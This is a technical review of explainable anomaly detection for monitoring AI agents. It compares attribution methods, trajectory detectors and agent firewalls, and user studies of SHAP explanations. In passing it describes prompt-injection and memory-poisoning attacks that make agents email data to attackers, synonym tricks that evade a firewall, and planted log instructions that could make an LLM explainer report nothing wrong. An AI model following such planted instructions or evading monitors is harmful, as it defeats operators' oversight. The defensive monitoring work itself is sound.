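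One detector, which combines an autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture, was especially hard to explain. On the heart data, no explanation method scored above 0.19 with it, and Takeishi and Kawahara's method scored 0.04, compared with about 0.02 for guessing. Yet all four detectors were similarly good at finding the planted anomalies, so an operator can't assume that a detector's breakdowns are accurate because its detection is.

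Breakdowns are harder to test on real anomalies because nobody has recorded which features made them anomalous. Takeishi and Kawahara used the feature that differed most between the normal and anomalous groups as a stand-in. With the Gaussian mixture, their method's score ranged from 0.97 on the thyroid data to 0.23 on the lymph data. The low score may be weak evidence about the method, because the feature that differs most across a whole group need not be the one that makes a particular case anomalous.

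### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids absent signals by comparing the flagged case with a whole reference case. It follows the straight line from the reference to the flagged case:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of the score with respect to signal i along the line)

where x is the flagged case and x′ the reference. Like Takeishi and Kawahara's method, integrated gradients needs a score that changes smoothly. The score from a set of decision trees moves in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere.

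The choice of reference can change which signal appears most responsible for the score, so Sipple and Youssef propose a rule for choosing it. They collect the training cases that the detector considers most normal, group them into clusters so that every mode of operation is represented, and pick the case nearest to the anomaly. For a session that reads 480 records in 20 minutes, this rule would choose a large job as the reference and attribute most of the score to the short duration.

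They tested this on readings from a faulty ventilation unit and from an aircraft engine whose fuel pump partly failed in flight. Technicians marked the measurements relevant to each fault, and each of these received an equal share of the blame. The Attribution Error is the average difference between a method's blame and the technicians':

error = (1/D) × Σ |B_d − β_d|

where D is the number of measurements, B_d is the blame that the method gives to measurement d, and β_d is the technicians' share.

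| | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation unit (12 measurements) | 7.5% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Aircraft engine (16 measurements) | 6.0% | 7.4% | 12.8% |

The percentages look small because the formula divides by the number of measurements. A method that assigned no blame to any measurement would have an error of 1/12 (8.3%) on the ventilation data and 1/16 (6.3%) on the aircraft data. Integrated gradients does only slightly better. If its blame adds up to 1, an error of 7.5% across 12 measurements means that about 45% of the blame is assigned to the wrong measurements. These figures may somewhat overstate the method's error, since the technicians found it impractical to say which of the relevant measurements mattered more. The comparison between methods also covers only two faults, even though the datasets contain 854 anomalous readings.

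### Explaining the prediction instead of the anomaly

Some monitoring systems predict a value and raise an alert when the observed value is far from the prediction. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) proves that Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME do not explain that gap. The paper's example is a building's energy use, but the same problem can also arise when monitoring an agent.

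Suppose a model predicts two tool calls for each document an agent processes. A typical session has 10 documents and the flagged session has 50, so the model predicts 100 calls instead of the usual 20. Integrated gradients attributes the extra 80 calls to the number of documents, whether the agent actually made 5, 100 or 400 calls, because the observed count doesn't affect the slope of the prediction. Subtracting the observed count from the prediction doesn't change the slope either, so it doesn't help. If the agent made 400 calls, the reviewer needs to know why that is unusual, but the breakdown only explains why the model predicted 100.

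The proof applies to the plain difference between prediction and observation, but not to an anomaly score such as the squared difference, whose slope depends on the observed count. If the operator attributes the squared difference, the 50 documents would get a negative contribution with 400 calls, because a big job accounts for part of the high count, and a positive one with 5 calls. Takeishi and Kawahara also attribute the anomaly score itself, as do Sipple and Youssef. An operator who buys an explanation tool should check whether it explains the score or the prediction behind it.

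Idé and Abe propose a different kind of explanation, called likelihood compensation. It looks for the change to the inputs, within a limited range, that would make the observed value most likely. In the example, 400 calls would be normal for 200 documents, so the explanation is "150 documents too few". A reviewer may find this easier to act on than a contribution, because it suggests checking for work that the document count missed. But it isn't a breakdown, because it doesn't divide the score among the signals.

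### Which words and which steps?

Even an accurate list of signals can leave a reviewer with a long log to search. Some systems instead break the score down by location in the log and highlight the words or steps that raised it.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, present XG-Guard, which looks for compromised agents in a group of agents that talk to one another. It turns each agent's response, and each token in it, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average across the group is the theme of the conversation, and agents that depart from the theme get high scores:

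score = W + c × T

W measures how far the agent's whole response is from the theme, and T is the average distance of its tokens from the theme. Both are standardised. The factor c is the covariance of the two measures, which is positive when they tend to rank the agents in the same order. A token's contribution is c times its distance from the theme.

These contributions account only for the second term. If an agent's response as a whole is far off topic, W can raise the alert by itself, and the highlighted tokens would not show this. Each contribution also reflects more than its own token, because XG-Guard mixes in the numbers for the whole response and for neighbouring agents' messages before it measures the token's distance. Pan and colleagues report that punctuation marks are sometimes highlighted, which they attribute to the language model storing surrounding context in them.

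XG-Guard detects attacks well, with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.996 across six kinds of simulated attack and four ways of connecting the agents. The only evidence for its explanations is a set of example dialogues in which it highlights phrases such as "find the personal details". These examples show that the method can work, but not how often it highlights the wrong words.

Steps are easier to test, because people can mark the step where a failed run went wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, do this with DuoTrace, an autoencoder trained on successful runs. It tries to rebuild each step of a failed run, and the steps it rebuilds badly get high scores. An early mistake can make everything after it look strange, so DuoTrace also rewards sudden increases:

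R = Z + α × max(0, Z − Z_parent)

Z is the step's standardised score, Z_parent is the score of the step that triggered it, and α sets how much weight the increase from Z_parent to Z gets. If α is 1, a step with a Z of 2.5 and a Z_parent of 2.4 gets an adjusted score of 2.6, while a step with a Z of 1.9 and a Z_parent of 0.1 gets 3.7. The second step ranks higher because the problem seems to start there.

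DuoTrace keeps the 20% of steps with the highest scores, adds the steps directly before and after each of them, and passes the extract to a language model, which names the step responsible for the failure. On 184 failed runs, this raised the accuracy of GPT-5, by then a year old, from 16% to 30%. The best combination, which used a specialised method called CORRECT, went from 42% to 50%, so it still named the wrong step half the time. A shorter log evidently helps the language model. However, every run in the test had failed, whereas most alerts in practice are false, and DuoTrace would select the top 20% of steps even in a run where nothing went wrong. Zhang and colleagues treat the scores as a way to pick out suspect steps, and don't claim that they establish what caused the failure.

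An operator could use DuoTrace to show which signals made a step score highly. Each step's score is a weighted sum of errors for the agent's role, the tool it used, the content of the step, its relation to the task and to earlier steps, and the number of tokens, so it can be broken down by signal. However, Takeishi and Kawahara point out that an autoencoder can reconstruct a normal feature badly when a related feature is abnormal, so the breakdown could attribute a high score to the wrong signal.

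### A detector that carries its own attribution

Diop's WAND draws 1,024 random directions through the data, each a weighted mixture of the signals, and measures how far a case lies from the median along each one. Directions in which the case is extreme raise its score, and their weights show which signals were responsible. The explanation therefore comes from the same directions that flagged the case, rather than from probing the detector from outside.

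For example, suppose a direction weights records by 0.8 and duration by −0.6. If a session is 2 units above the median on records and 2 units below it on duration, its distance along this direction is 1.6 + 1.2 = 2.8. The records account for 57% of that distance and the short duration for 43%. WAND averages these shares over all the directions that flagged the session.

The shares always add up to 100%, but they don't show whether each signal raised or lowered the score. Suppose another session is 4 units above the median on records and 2 units above it on duration. Its distance is 3.2 − 1.2 = 2.0, so the long duration makes the session less unusual. WAND still gives duration a 27% share because it uses absolute values. It also marks each signal as unusually high or low, but that doesn't show the signal's effect on the score, so a reviewer could easily think the long duration made the session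 more suspicious.

Diop compared WAND's explanations with those of other methods on planted anomalies in artificial data with 50 to 200 features. Some anomalies had several features that were each unusual, while others had nearly normal values in a rare combination. The table gives the AUC for separating altered features from unaltered ones. WAND has two explanation modes, one with shares taken from the directions and one based on the slope of the score.

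| Method | Unusual values | Unusual combinations |
|---|---|---|
| WAND, from directions | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| WAND, from slopes | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| ECOD (additive) | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| SHAP applied to WAND | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LIME applied to WAND | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Diop emphasises that WAND leads in both columns. The second column may matter more for monitoring agents, since an attack can consist of steps that are each ordinary, but all the methods are weak there. WAND detected these anomalies well, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.53 for ECOD, but its explanations often missed the features involved, so a reviewer could not rely on the breakdown.

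WAND also takes much less computation to explain. SHAP queried the detector 9,745 times for each explanation, which took about 0.23 seconds, while WAND needed no extra queries. The difference hardly matters if the operator explains only alerts, since SHAP would need about 7 seconds a day for the 30 alerts that Salesforce's system produces. But if the detector were a language model acting as judge, at one cent per query, a single SHAP explanation would cost almost $100.

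### Removing the blamed signals

Planted anomalies test whether a breakdown is accurate. Diop tested faithfulness with deletion and insertion, which don't require knowing what was wrong. The deletion test replaces the most-blamed signals with their medians, one at a time, and measures how quickly the score falls. The insertion test restores the original values and measures how quickly the score rises again. If the breakdown is faithful, a few signals should account for most of the change.

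Diop's combined measure runs from −1 to 1, and random explanations score about 0. On 33 real datasets, WAND's two modes averaged 0.63 and 0.60, SHAP 0.52, LIME 0.34 and ECOD 0.29. However, the test favours WAND because it removes a signal by setting it to the median, and WAND's explanations measure how far each signal is from the median. A method that defines absence differently would score lower even if it applied its own definition perfectly. ECOD's figure is also hard to compare with the rest because ECOD explained its own score, while SHAP and LIME explained WAND's.

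Replacing signals with medians can also create impossible sessions, such as one with 500 records read in zero seconds, and the detector may score these highly. An operator running a deletion test on agent data should probably replace the blamed signals with values from a similar ordinary session instead.

### A simulated analyst

Siddiqui and colleagues judged feature-by-feature explanations by how many features an analyst had to see before recognising a true anomaly, with fewer being better. They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used classifiers trained on the correct labels as simulated analysts. An anomaly counted as recognised once the classifier's estimated probability that the case was normal fell below a threshold of 10%, 20% or 30%.

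The team ran this test on more than 10,000 small benchmarks made from seven datasets, and every method beat a random order. Methods that measure how unusual a feature is on its own did at least as well as methods that remove the feature and measure the change in score, and often did much better. One plausible reason is that features can be redundant. If an agent's refusals and its new recipient would each be enough to raise the alarm, removing either one changes the score little, so both look unimportant.

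On a benchmark of about 620,000 network connections, the better methods needed little more than one feature on average. This suggests that the first feature listed in a breakdown is sometimes enough. But the attacks in this benchmark were easy to spot, and the detector ranked all of them near the top.

This test combines faithfulness, accuracy and the quality of the detector. When the team replaced the detector with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the explanations improved. It also counts only true anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that revealing features in this order may not help an analyst clear a normal case, and most alerts are about normal cases. An explanation that quickly convinces analysts of a threat might also convince them when there isn't one. (Whether real people judge alerts better with a breakdown is a separate question.)

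### When correct methods disagree

Two methods can disagree even if neither has made a mistake. Suppose the detector from the Shapley example uses the formula

score = 10a + 20b + 30a²b

where a and b run from 0 (no signal) to 1 (the observed level). The scores are 0, 10, 20 and 60, as before. Four methods divide the 60 points as follows:

| Method | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each signal alone | 10 | 20 | 30 |
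| Remove each signal from the full case | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Integrated gradients | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Shapley values use only the four scores at the corners, while integrated gradients also depends on how the score behaves between them. Both breakdowns add up to 60, so the sum doesn't show which is better. The two methods measure slightly different things, and a reviewer who wants to know whether the alert would disappear without the refusals needs the second row, which shows this directly.

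Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence that either is right if they share most of their mathematics. Idé and Abe show that Shapley values and integrated gradients averaged over many references are the same up to second order, so they can differ only if the score has curves or interactions more complicated than a product of two signals. If the a² in the formula were a plain a, both methods would give 25 and 35. Diop finds that WAND's two modes usually rank features similarly, with a correlation of 0.80, but this is weak evidence for the same reason, since both modes measure distance from the same medians.

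*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a more general limit on methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients. For flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. The result covers methods whose contributions add up to the change in the output, and whose contributions for a sum of models equal the sum of the contributions for each model.

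For example, suppose two detectors both score a session at 0 if the agent reads 10 records and at 3 if it reads 50. The first detector's score rises steadily between those points, while the second's climbs to 5 at 40 records and then falls back to 3. Both methods give the record count a contribution of +3 for each detector. But if the agent had read 45 records instead of 50, the first detector's score would have been lower and the second's higher.

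Attributions may still be useful, but the theorem shows that contributions can't settle such questions without further knowledge of the detector. In a plain weighted sum, the published weights provide that knowledge. With an opaque detector, the operator can usually test the question directly by changing the number of records to 45 and scoring the session again. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend this kind of direct test once the user has decided what they want to know.

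### Explanations written by language models

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring system for groups of agents. Autoencoders trained on logs of normal activity detect anomalies, and language models write the explanations. One autoencoder covers how each agent runs, such as its running time and token use, another covers the meaning of what the agents write, and a third combines the two. The system raises an alert when it reconstructs a log poorly.

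Two language-model agents then explain the alert. One reads the log and either assigns it a category from a list of known failures, such as bias or a planted instruction, or judges it benign. The other uses this category and the log to name the first agent that went wrong and describe how the failure spread.

As Solomon and colleagues describe them, neither agent receives the errors that produced the score. Suppose the detector raises an alert because a monitored agent took ten times as long as usual, and the log also contains a biased sentence that barely affected the score. The explanation may well be about the bias. That explanation could be true and even useful, but it would not give the reason for the alert. An operator who tried to reduce false alerts by working on bias would see no improvement, because the slow agent would keep triggering them.

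For the same reason, a good rating from human readers isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful to the detector's calculation. Readers can judge whether the text is clear, plausible and consistent with the log, but they can't judge whether it is faithful unless they also see how the detector calculated the score. If the system attached the same text to a score with completely different causes, they would have no reason to change their rating. A high rating is evidence that people like the text and, if they checked it against a known fault, that it is accurate.

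An explainer that ignores the score can still act as a second opinion, and it may save a reviewer some work if it classifies a log as benign. But the operator should then present its output as a separate judgement and measure how often it is wrong. An attacker can also manipulate it in a way that wouldn't work on a table of contributions, because the log may contain the instructions that hijacked the agent. A language model that reads them might follow them and report that nothing is wrong.

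An operator who wants a written explanation of the score could give the language model the breakdown along with the log, then use ordinary software to check that every number in the explanation matches the breakdown. The operator could also swap the contributions of two signals in the breakdown and leave the log unchanged. If the explanation still attributes the score to the same signal, the model is basing it on the log instead of the breakdown.

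## How much detection accuracy does a readable score give up?

An additive score can use only the signals and pairs of signals that its designer included. An opaque detector can combine its inputs in any way that separates bad sessions from ordinary ones, so with enough data it should be at least as accurate. On ordinary tables of numbers, the difference in accuracy is often close to zero. Hardly anyone has measured it for AI agents, because most studies compare one opaque detector with another.

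### What a plain sum misses

Suppose an agent has one account for a test system and another for the live system. Half of its ordinary sessions use only the test account, and the other half use only the live one. Half of the bad sessions use both, because someone is copying live data into the test system. The other half use neither, because the agent is using a password it found.

| Accounts used | Ordinary sessions | Bad sessions | Sum of the two signals | Pair term |
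|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test only | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Live only | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Each signal appears in half of the ordinary sessions and half of the bad ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and its weight of evidence is zero. A logistic regression on the two signals would give both a weight of zero and every session the same score.

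An operator could still set the weights by hand, but no choice of weights gives an AUC above 0.5. For example, with a weight of 1 on each signal and a threshold of 1.5, the score would catch the sessions that use both accounts but rank those that use neither as the safest.

A single pair term separates the two classes perfectly. If a and b are the two signals, the term is

1 − a − b + 2ab

which equals 1 when the signals agree and 0 when they differ. The breakdown can then show a line such as "used neither of its accounts: +1".

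Real data is rarely this extreme, but the weakness is real. In Diop's test on unusual combinations, ECOD did barely better than chance.

Pair terms have limits too, since Yu and colleagues' 42 signals form 861 pairs, far more than anyone would read in a breakdown. Pair terms can also miss a pattern that involves three signals. For example, ordinary sessions might always show one or all three of the signals, while bad sessions always show none or two. If every combination is equally common within its class, the two classes look the same on any pair of signals.

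### An additive detector with pairs

Chang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Tabular Anomaly Detection*, present DIAD, a detector for general tables of data. It uses a type of model called GA²M:

g(y) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here g(y) is the score, f₀ a constant, each fⱼ a curve for one feature, and each fⱼₖ a surface for one pair of features. Unlike a weight, a curve can raise the score for both very low and very high values. A designer can plot every curve as a line and every surface as a heat map, and the plots show exactly what the model computes.

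DIAD learns the curves and surfaces from how empty each region of the data is. It defines the sparsity of a region as

sparsity = share of the possible range / share of the cases

In Chang and colleagues' example, blood pressure readings range from 0 to 400. The region above 300 covers a quarter of that range. If only 0.1% of patients fall there, its sparsity is 0.25 / 0.001 = 250. DIAD builds many small decision trees, each using at most two features, and chooses splits that make the sparsity vary as much as possible between regions. It then rescales the sparsities and adds them across the trees.

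For one breast scan, the breakdown includes a line for medium area combined with a medium grey level. Neither value is unusual alone, but few scans have both.

The table shows the AUC of DIAD and three other detectors. COPOD, a predecessor of ECOD, adds up tail probabilities for single features. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and gives high scores to cases that end up alone after only a few splits. SCAD is a neural network.

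| Dataset | COPOD (single features) | DIAD (with pairs) | Isolation Forest | SCAD (neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 datasets | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.812 | 0.803 |
| Fraud | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Backdoor (network attacks) | 0.789 | 0.911 | 0.748 | 0.918 |
| Vowels (speech) | 0.496 | 0.783 | 0.749 | 0.908 |

On average, the two readable detectors give up no accuracy. On the fraud data, even single features are enough. On the network attacks, COPOD is far behind the neural network, but DIAD nearly matches it. One would expect this if the attacks show up in pairs of features, though DIAD also differs from COPOD in other ways. On the speech data, DIAD is much further behind than an operator would expect from the averages, while a method that only measures the distance to the nearest cases reaches 0.975.

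*Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) provides limited evidence, from a neural network trained on tabular data, on how many pairs of columns a score needs. The paper changes two columns to their usual values together and measures the non-additive part of the effect. This part differed significantly between anomalies and normal cases for 31 of 91 pairs, after correction for multiple testing. For the other 60 pairs, it was small and often changed sign between training runs.

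That suggests using an opaque detector to find the pairs worth adding to a readable score. Thirty-one extra lines are a lot, but most would be near zero in any one alert. The result comes from one model and doesn't show how much accuracy the 31 pairs would recover.

### Is there a trade-off at all?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that complex models often do little better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features, and that people too readily assume accurate models must be opaque. She also argued that a readable model can end up more accurate, because people can see its mistakes and correct them.

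ADBench, a 2022 benchmark of anomaly detectors, fits the first claim. It ran 30 detectors on 57 datasets and found that none of those that learn without labels was significantly better than the rest. These detectors included neural networks as well as HBOS and ECOD.

DIAD gives an example of the second claim. One dataset contains proposals for school funding, and the 5% rated outstanding count as anomalies. Before training on labels, DIAD gave higher anomaly scores to proposals that were not fully funded, because they were rarer. But outstanding proposals tend to be fully funded, so the curve relating funding status to the score sloped the wrong way. Training on labelled cases reversed it. Chang and colleagues note that a designer who sees such a curve could also correct it by hand. An opaque detector could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

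Labels also helped the readable model, DIAD, whose average AUC across 15 datasets rose from 0.871 without labels to 0.894 with five labelled anomalies and 0.910 with 120. DevNet, a neural network designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies, reached 0.830 with five and 0.854 with 120. An operator with only five labelled incidents shouldn't expect quite the same gain, because the team also used labelled validation data, 16% of each dataset, to choose between versions of the model.

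The usual reply to Rudin is that her argument applies to tables, while an agent's log is mostly text. No column records whether an email reveals a patient's diagnosis, or whether the ninth step makes sense given the first eight. To determine either, a detector needs a learned representation, which is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text.

The whole score doesn't have to be opaque, even though the reply is right about what is in the text. A language model can answer one narrow question, such as "does this email contain health data?", and an additive score can use the answer as a signal. The reviewer would have to trust or check that answer, but could still see how much it added to the score. Yu and colleagues' comparison also showed that named signals can compete with text, at least on AUC.

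### Two detectors that read whole trajectories

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, makes the case for learned representations. The detector converts the task and each step of the agent's plan into lists of numbers. It then checks whether the plan fits the task, and whether a recurrent neural network, which reads the steps in order, can reconstruct the sequence. Its training combines the two aims:

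L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The first term is small when a plan is closer to its own task than to other tasks. The second is small when the network can rebuild the plan from a compressed version. A network trained on both terms had an F1 of 0.92 on validation data, while networks trained on only one term had F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.75.

To create anomalies, Advani asked GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into good plans. In a telecoms task about roaming charges and a phone upgrade, for example, it added a search for new apps. On these synthetic faults, Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.88 on one source of plans, 0.94 on the other, and 0.92 on the two combined. The best of three language model judges, all run through an online service, scored 0.95 on the combined set. But Trajectory Guard took 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics card, while the judges took 557 to 735.

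The simpler detectors did badly, but they weren't readable alternatives. Advani averaged the numbers for all the steps in a plan and gave the result to standard methods such as Isolation Forest. The numbers don't have names a reviewer would understand, and averaging them hides a single odd step. Isolation Forest had an F1 of 0.53, lower than the score of about 0.63 from flagging every plan in the test.

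A few named signals might have done better. GPT-5 inserted extra steps, so the faulty plans are probably longer than the good ones they came from, and counting steps could identify some of them. A signal for tools that rarely appear in this kind of task could catch more. Without a comparison against such signals, the results show that order and context matter, but they don't show that a readable score can't use either.

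Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections of failures, where it had recall of 0.86 and 0.92. Neither collection contained ordinary sessions, so these tests can't measure false alerts, and a detector that flagged everything would have had recall of 1.00. In the synthetic test, the reported precision and recall imply that Trajectory Guard flagged about 5% of the good plans. At that rate, its precision would be about 16% if 1 in 100 plans were bad, and about 2% if 1 in 1,000 were.

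The evidence for TrajAD, the detector that identifies the first faulty step, has similar gaps. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model on synthetic faults and compared it with four models of similar or slightly larger size that lacked this training. Its F1, averaged over the normal and faulty classes, was 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the best of the others. It found the faulty step and described the error acceptably in 54% of cases, while the others did both in less than 10%.

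A third of the faults in that test are inefficiencies such as loops and detours. In one example, TrajAD detects that an agent is repeating a cleaning action, but an untrained model doesn't. A signal that counts repeated actions might also detect this, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. Their figures imply that TrajAD misclassifies roughly 17% of trajectories. If it errs equally often on faulty and normal trajectories, its precision would be about 5% when 1 in 100 trajectories is faulty.

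The better argument for TrajAD is that it transfers well to new environments. It had an F1 of 0.83 on tasks in simulated physical environments when all such tasks were left out of its training, almost the same as a version trained on them. A detector built on named signals would probably need new ones for such a different environment.

### A readable firewall

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, a readable detector that takes the order of actions into account. It uses a map of permitted steps, built from records of harmless sessions, instead of an additive score. Each point on the map represents a tool and up to three tools called just before it. Each path from one point to another also has limits on the arguments, such as a range of amounts or a list of recipients.

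Suppose a support agent always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If a planted instruction makes it send an email straight after reading the ticket, Praetor finds no earlier example of that path and blocks the call. A reviewer can check the one-line reason, "email directly after reading a ticket: never seen before", in the log.

In three structured workflows from a public benchmark, 2.2% of attacks succeeded against Praetor and 12.8% against Aegis, a firewall that judges each call without considering earlier ones. Praetor added 2.2 milliseconds per call and caused 2.0% of harmless tasks to fail. The comparison with Aegis shows the value of knowing the order of calls, but it is weak evidence about how readable detectors compare with opaque ones, because Aegis relies largely on rules and simple statistics.

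Praetor depends on agents doing routine work. The attack success rate averaged 5.6% across the benchmark's five workflows, which implies about 11% in the two less structured ones. Dang designed it for agents with one narrow role and few tools, and warns that it would block more harmless tasks if an agent's work were varied.

Praetor's weakest part was also its least readable. For text arguments, it can learn a region of similar meanings instead of an exact list of permitted values, and attackers who substituted synonyms evaded those limits in 18% of attempts. Dang concludes that sensitive arguments need an exact list. Such a list is also easier to read.

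### One rule against a forest

Only one of these agent studies compares a readable rule with an opaque detector on the same data. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies attacks in which a planted document makes an agent store a harmful instruction in its memory. In a later session, the agent retrieves the instruction and emails information to the attacker.

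Leong computed 19 features from the names, order and number of tool calls in 2,520 attacked sessions. A random forest (a combination of many decision trees) reached an AUC of 0.99, while a single rule, "the agent read from memory before it sent an email", reached 0.956. The forest's lead is doubtful, because its AUC fell to 0.907 under a stricter split that reduced leakage between training and test data. The sessions contained only 22 different combinations of feature values, and a lookup table of those combinations did as well as the forest.

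All 2,520 sessions contained a planted instruction, so the high AUC shows only that both methods can separate attacks that succeeded from those that failed. It doesn't show that either can find attacks in ordinary traffic. When Leong ran the forest on 4,160 harmless sessions, it flagged 25% of those in which reading from memory was optional and 58% of those in which it was mandatory. It flagged exactly the harmless sessions in which the agent read from memory before sending an email, so on ordinary work it gave the same results as the rule but wasn't readable.

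Even with the lower of the two false alert rates, precision would be only 3.85% if 1 in 100 sessions were attacks. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails its team makes the same calls in the same order as an agent under attack, so no detector given only those calls can tell the two apart, however complex it is. Leong added a signal for whether the recipient was outside the organisation, but the combination still flagged 45% of the legitimate external emails in a separate test.

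The log also has to contain the relevant step. The forest flagged all 39 successful attacks in one test where the agent read its memory through a tool, but none of 57 when the surrounding software inserted the memory into the prompt automatically. Logging that insertion would help a readable detector as much as an opaque one.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares trained detectors with two rule-based security tools and finds that neither tool can replace a trained detector on the sessions tested. One tool checks only the agent's list of available tools before the agent starts, so it can't respond to anything the agent does. The other applies a ready-made set of rules. The result doesn't clearly favour opaque detectors over readable scores, because a fairer comparison would have used a readable score fitted to the same sessions.

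The table summarises the four main studies. Only Leong reports precision at realistic base rates, and the table gives the figure for the lower of the two false alert rates. The other precision figures are calculated from the reported error rates. For Praetor, each failed harmless task counts as a false alert and each failed attack as a true alert. The studies define "bad" differently, so the last column is not a ranking of the detectors.

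| Study | Faults or attacks | Comparison with a readable rival | Precision if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Inserted by GPT-5, plus two collections of failures | None with named signals | About 16% |
| Liu and colleagues | Synthetic | None | About 5% |
| Dang | Benchmark attacks | Praetor is itself readable | About 33% |
| Leong | Staged attacks | One rule, AUC 0.956 against 0.99 | 3.85% |

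### Choosing a detector, or using both

A readable score is the better choice when an agent has a narrow job, bad behaviour shows up in a few signals or pairs of signals, and reviewers can check those signals in the log. It is also easier to correct and seems to lose little accuracy under these conditions. An opaque detector is better when the evidence is in the meaning of the text, the order of many steps matters, or the agent's work is too varied for a list of signals to cover. An operator who isn't sure which case applies can run both on the same labelled sessions and compare false alerts at equal recall.

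Many operators will want to run a readable score on every session and an opaque detector only on sessions that score above a threshold. Suppose 10 of 10,000 daily sessions are bad. The readable score catches 90% of the bad sessions and flags 5% of the ordinary ones. On all sessions, the opaque detector would catch 95% of the bad ones and flag 2% of the ordinary ones. As a second pass, it flags 10% of the ordinary sessions it receives, because the first pass has selected the most unusual ones.

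| | Sessions the opaque detector reads | Bad sessions caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable score alone | 0 | 9.0 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Opaque detector alone | 10,000 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Readable score, then opaque detector | 509 | 8.6 | 50 | 15% |

If the opaque detector is a language model that costs one cent per session, using it only as a second pass costs about $5 a day instead of $100. This setup also raises 150 fewer false alerts than the opaque detector alone, but it misses roughly one more bad session each day. That may be acceptable for an agent that answers questions about holidays, but if the agent moves money, catching the extra session could be worth another $95 a day.

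The savings depend on the first detector passing on few sessions. A filter like Leong's would send about 2,500 to 5,800 of the 10,000 sessions to the second detector. The second detector also needs information that the first lacks, such as the content of the email, or it would tend to wrongly flag the same harmless sessions. In the current version of the paper, Leong no longer recommends the filter for this purpose, because reducing inspections doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

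The second pass can't recover a session that the first pass never sends it. In the example with two accounts, the sessions that use neither account get the lowest possible sum, so the opaque detector would never receive them. The operator could also send it a random 2% of the low-scoring sessions. With one bad session a day below the threshold, this would find one about every 50 days, which is too slow for protection but enough to show what the score is missing. If several of the sessions found this way share an unusual combination, the designer can add a pair term for it.

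Combining the detectors also makes the breakdown less complete, because the breakdown then shows only why a session reached the second detector, not why that detector confirmed the alert. If the first detector flagged a session for its many refusals and the second confirmed it because of a sentence in an email, a reviewer who sees only the breakdown would check the refusals instead of the email. The display should show the two results separately, with the additive breakdown for the first and, for the second, either a post-hoc attribution or a statement that the detector's output includes no explanation.

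## Do breakdowns help people judge alerts?

A correct breakdown is worth showing only if it helps people judge alerts better, faster or with less effort. A few experiments have tested this by giving people similar alerts with and without an explanation. The alerts came from data on incomes, school grades, online payments and network traffic, not from AI agents. Most of the explanations were post-hoc attributions. In the strictest experiment, the explanations did not improve people's decisions.

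### Students checking a classifier's alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested SHAP on 159 people, most of them students. Each alert was a case that a classifier had marked as positive, and participants judged whether the classifier was right. They always saw the case's features and the classifier's confidence score, so only the SHAP breakdown varied.

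In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged each of ten alerts first without SHAP and then with it. Their accuracy was 59% without the breakdown and 61% with it. Weerts and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect of a chosen size. It ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more, which is stronger evidence that SHAP made little difference than failing to find an effect would be.

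The design may have made it hard for SHAP to help, though. The students answered once before they saw the breakdown, so some probably stuck with their first answer. The classifier also used only five features, which people can take in without help.

The students rated their mental effort on a separate set of alerts, half of them with SHAP. On a nine-point scale, the average was 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it. Before making this comparison, the team excluded two of the five SHAP alerts because they had taken much less effort than the others. Excluding them would hide a benefit of SHAP if it was the reason they took less effort.

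The second experiment had 57 participants and a harder task, in which the classifier used 13 features to predict whether teenagers would pass mathematics. Each participant judged one set of alerts with SHAP and another without, and the team swapped the sets between two groups. SHAP had no significant effect on accuracy or effort, and the timing data did not suit the planned test. This result is weaker than the first one. The confidence interval for SHAP's effect on accuracy runs from half the odds of a correct answer to about 2.6 times the odds, so the experiment could have missed a large benefit or harm.

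The breakdown changed how people reasoned. In 5 of 14 alerts, participants who saw SHAP cited a feature noticeably more often than those who didn't. When judging one student, 11 of 29 people with SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of 20 without it. SHAP drew attention to features that people would otherwise have ignored, but it did not measurably improve their answers.

### Three fraud analysts and a balanced sample

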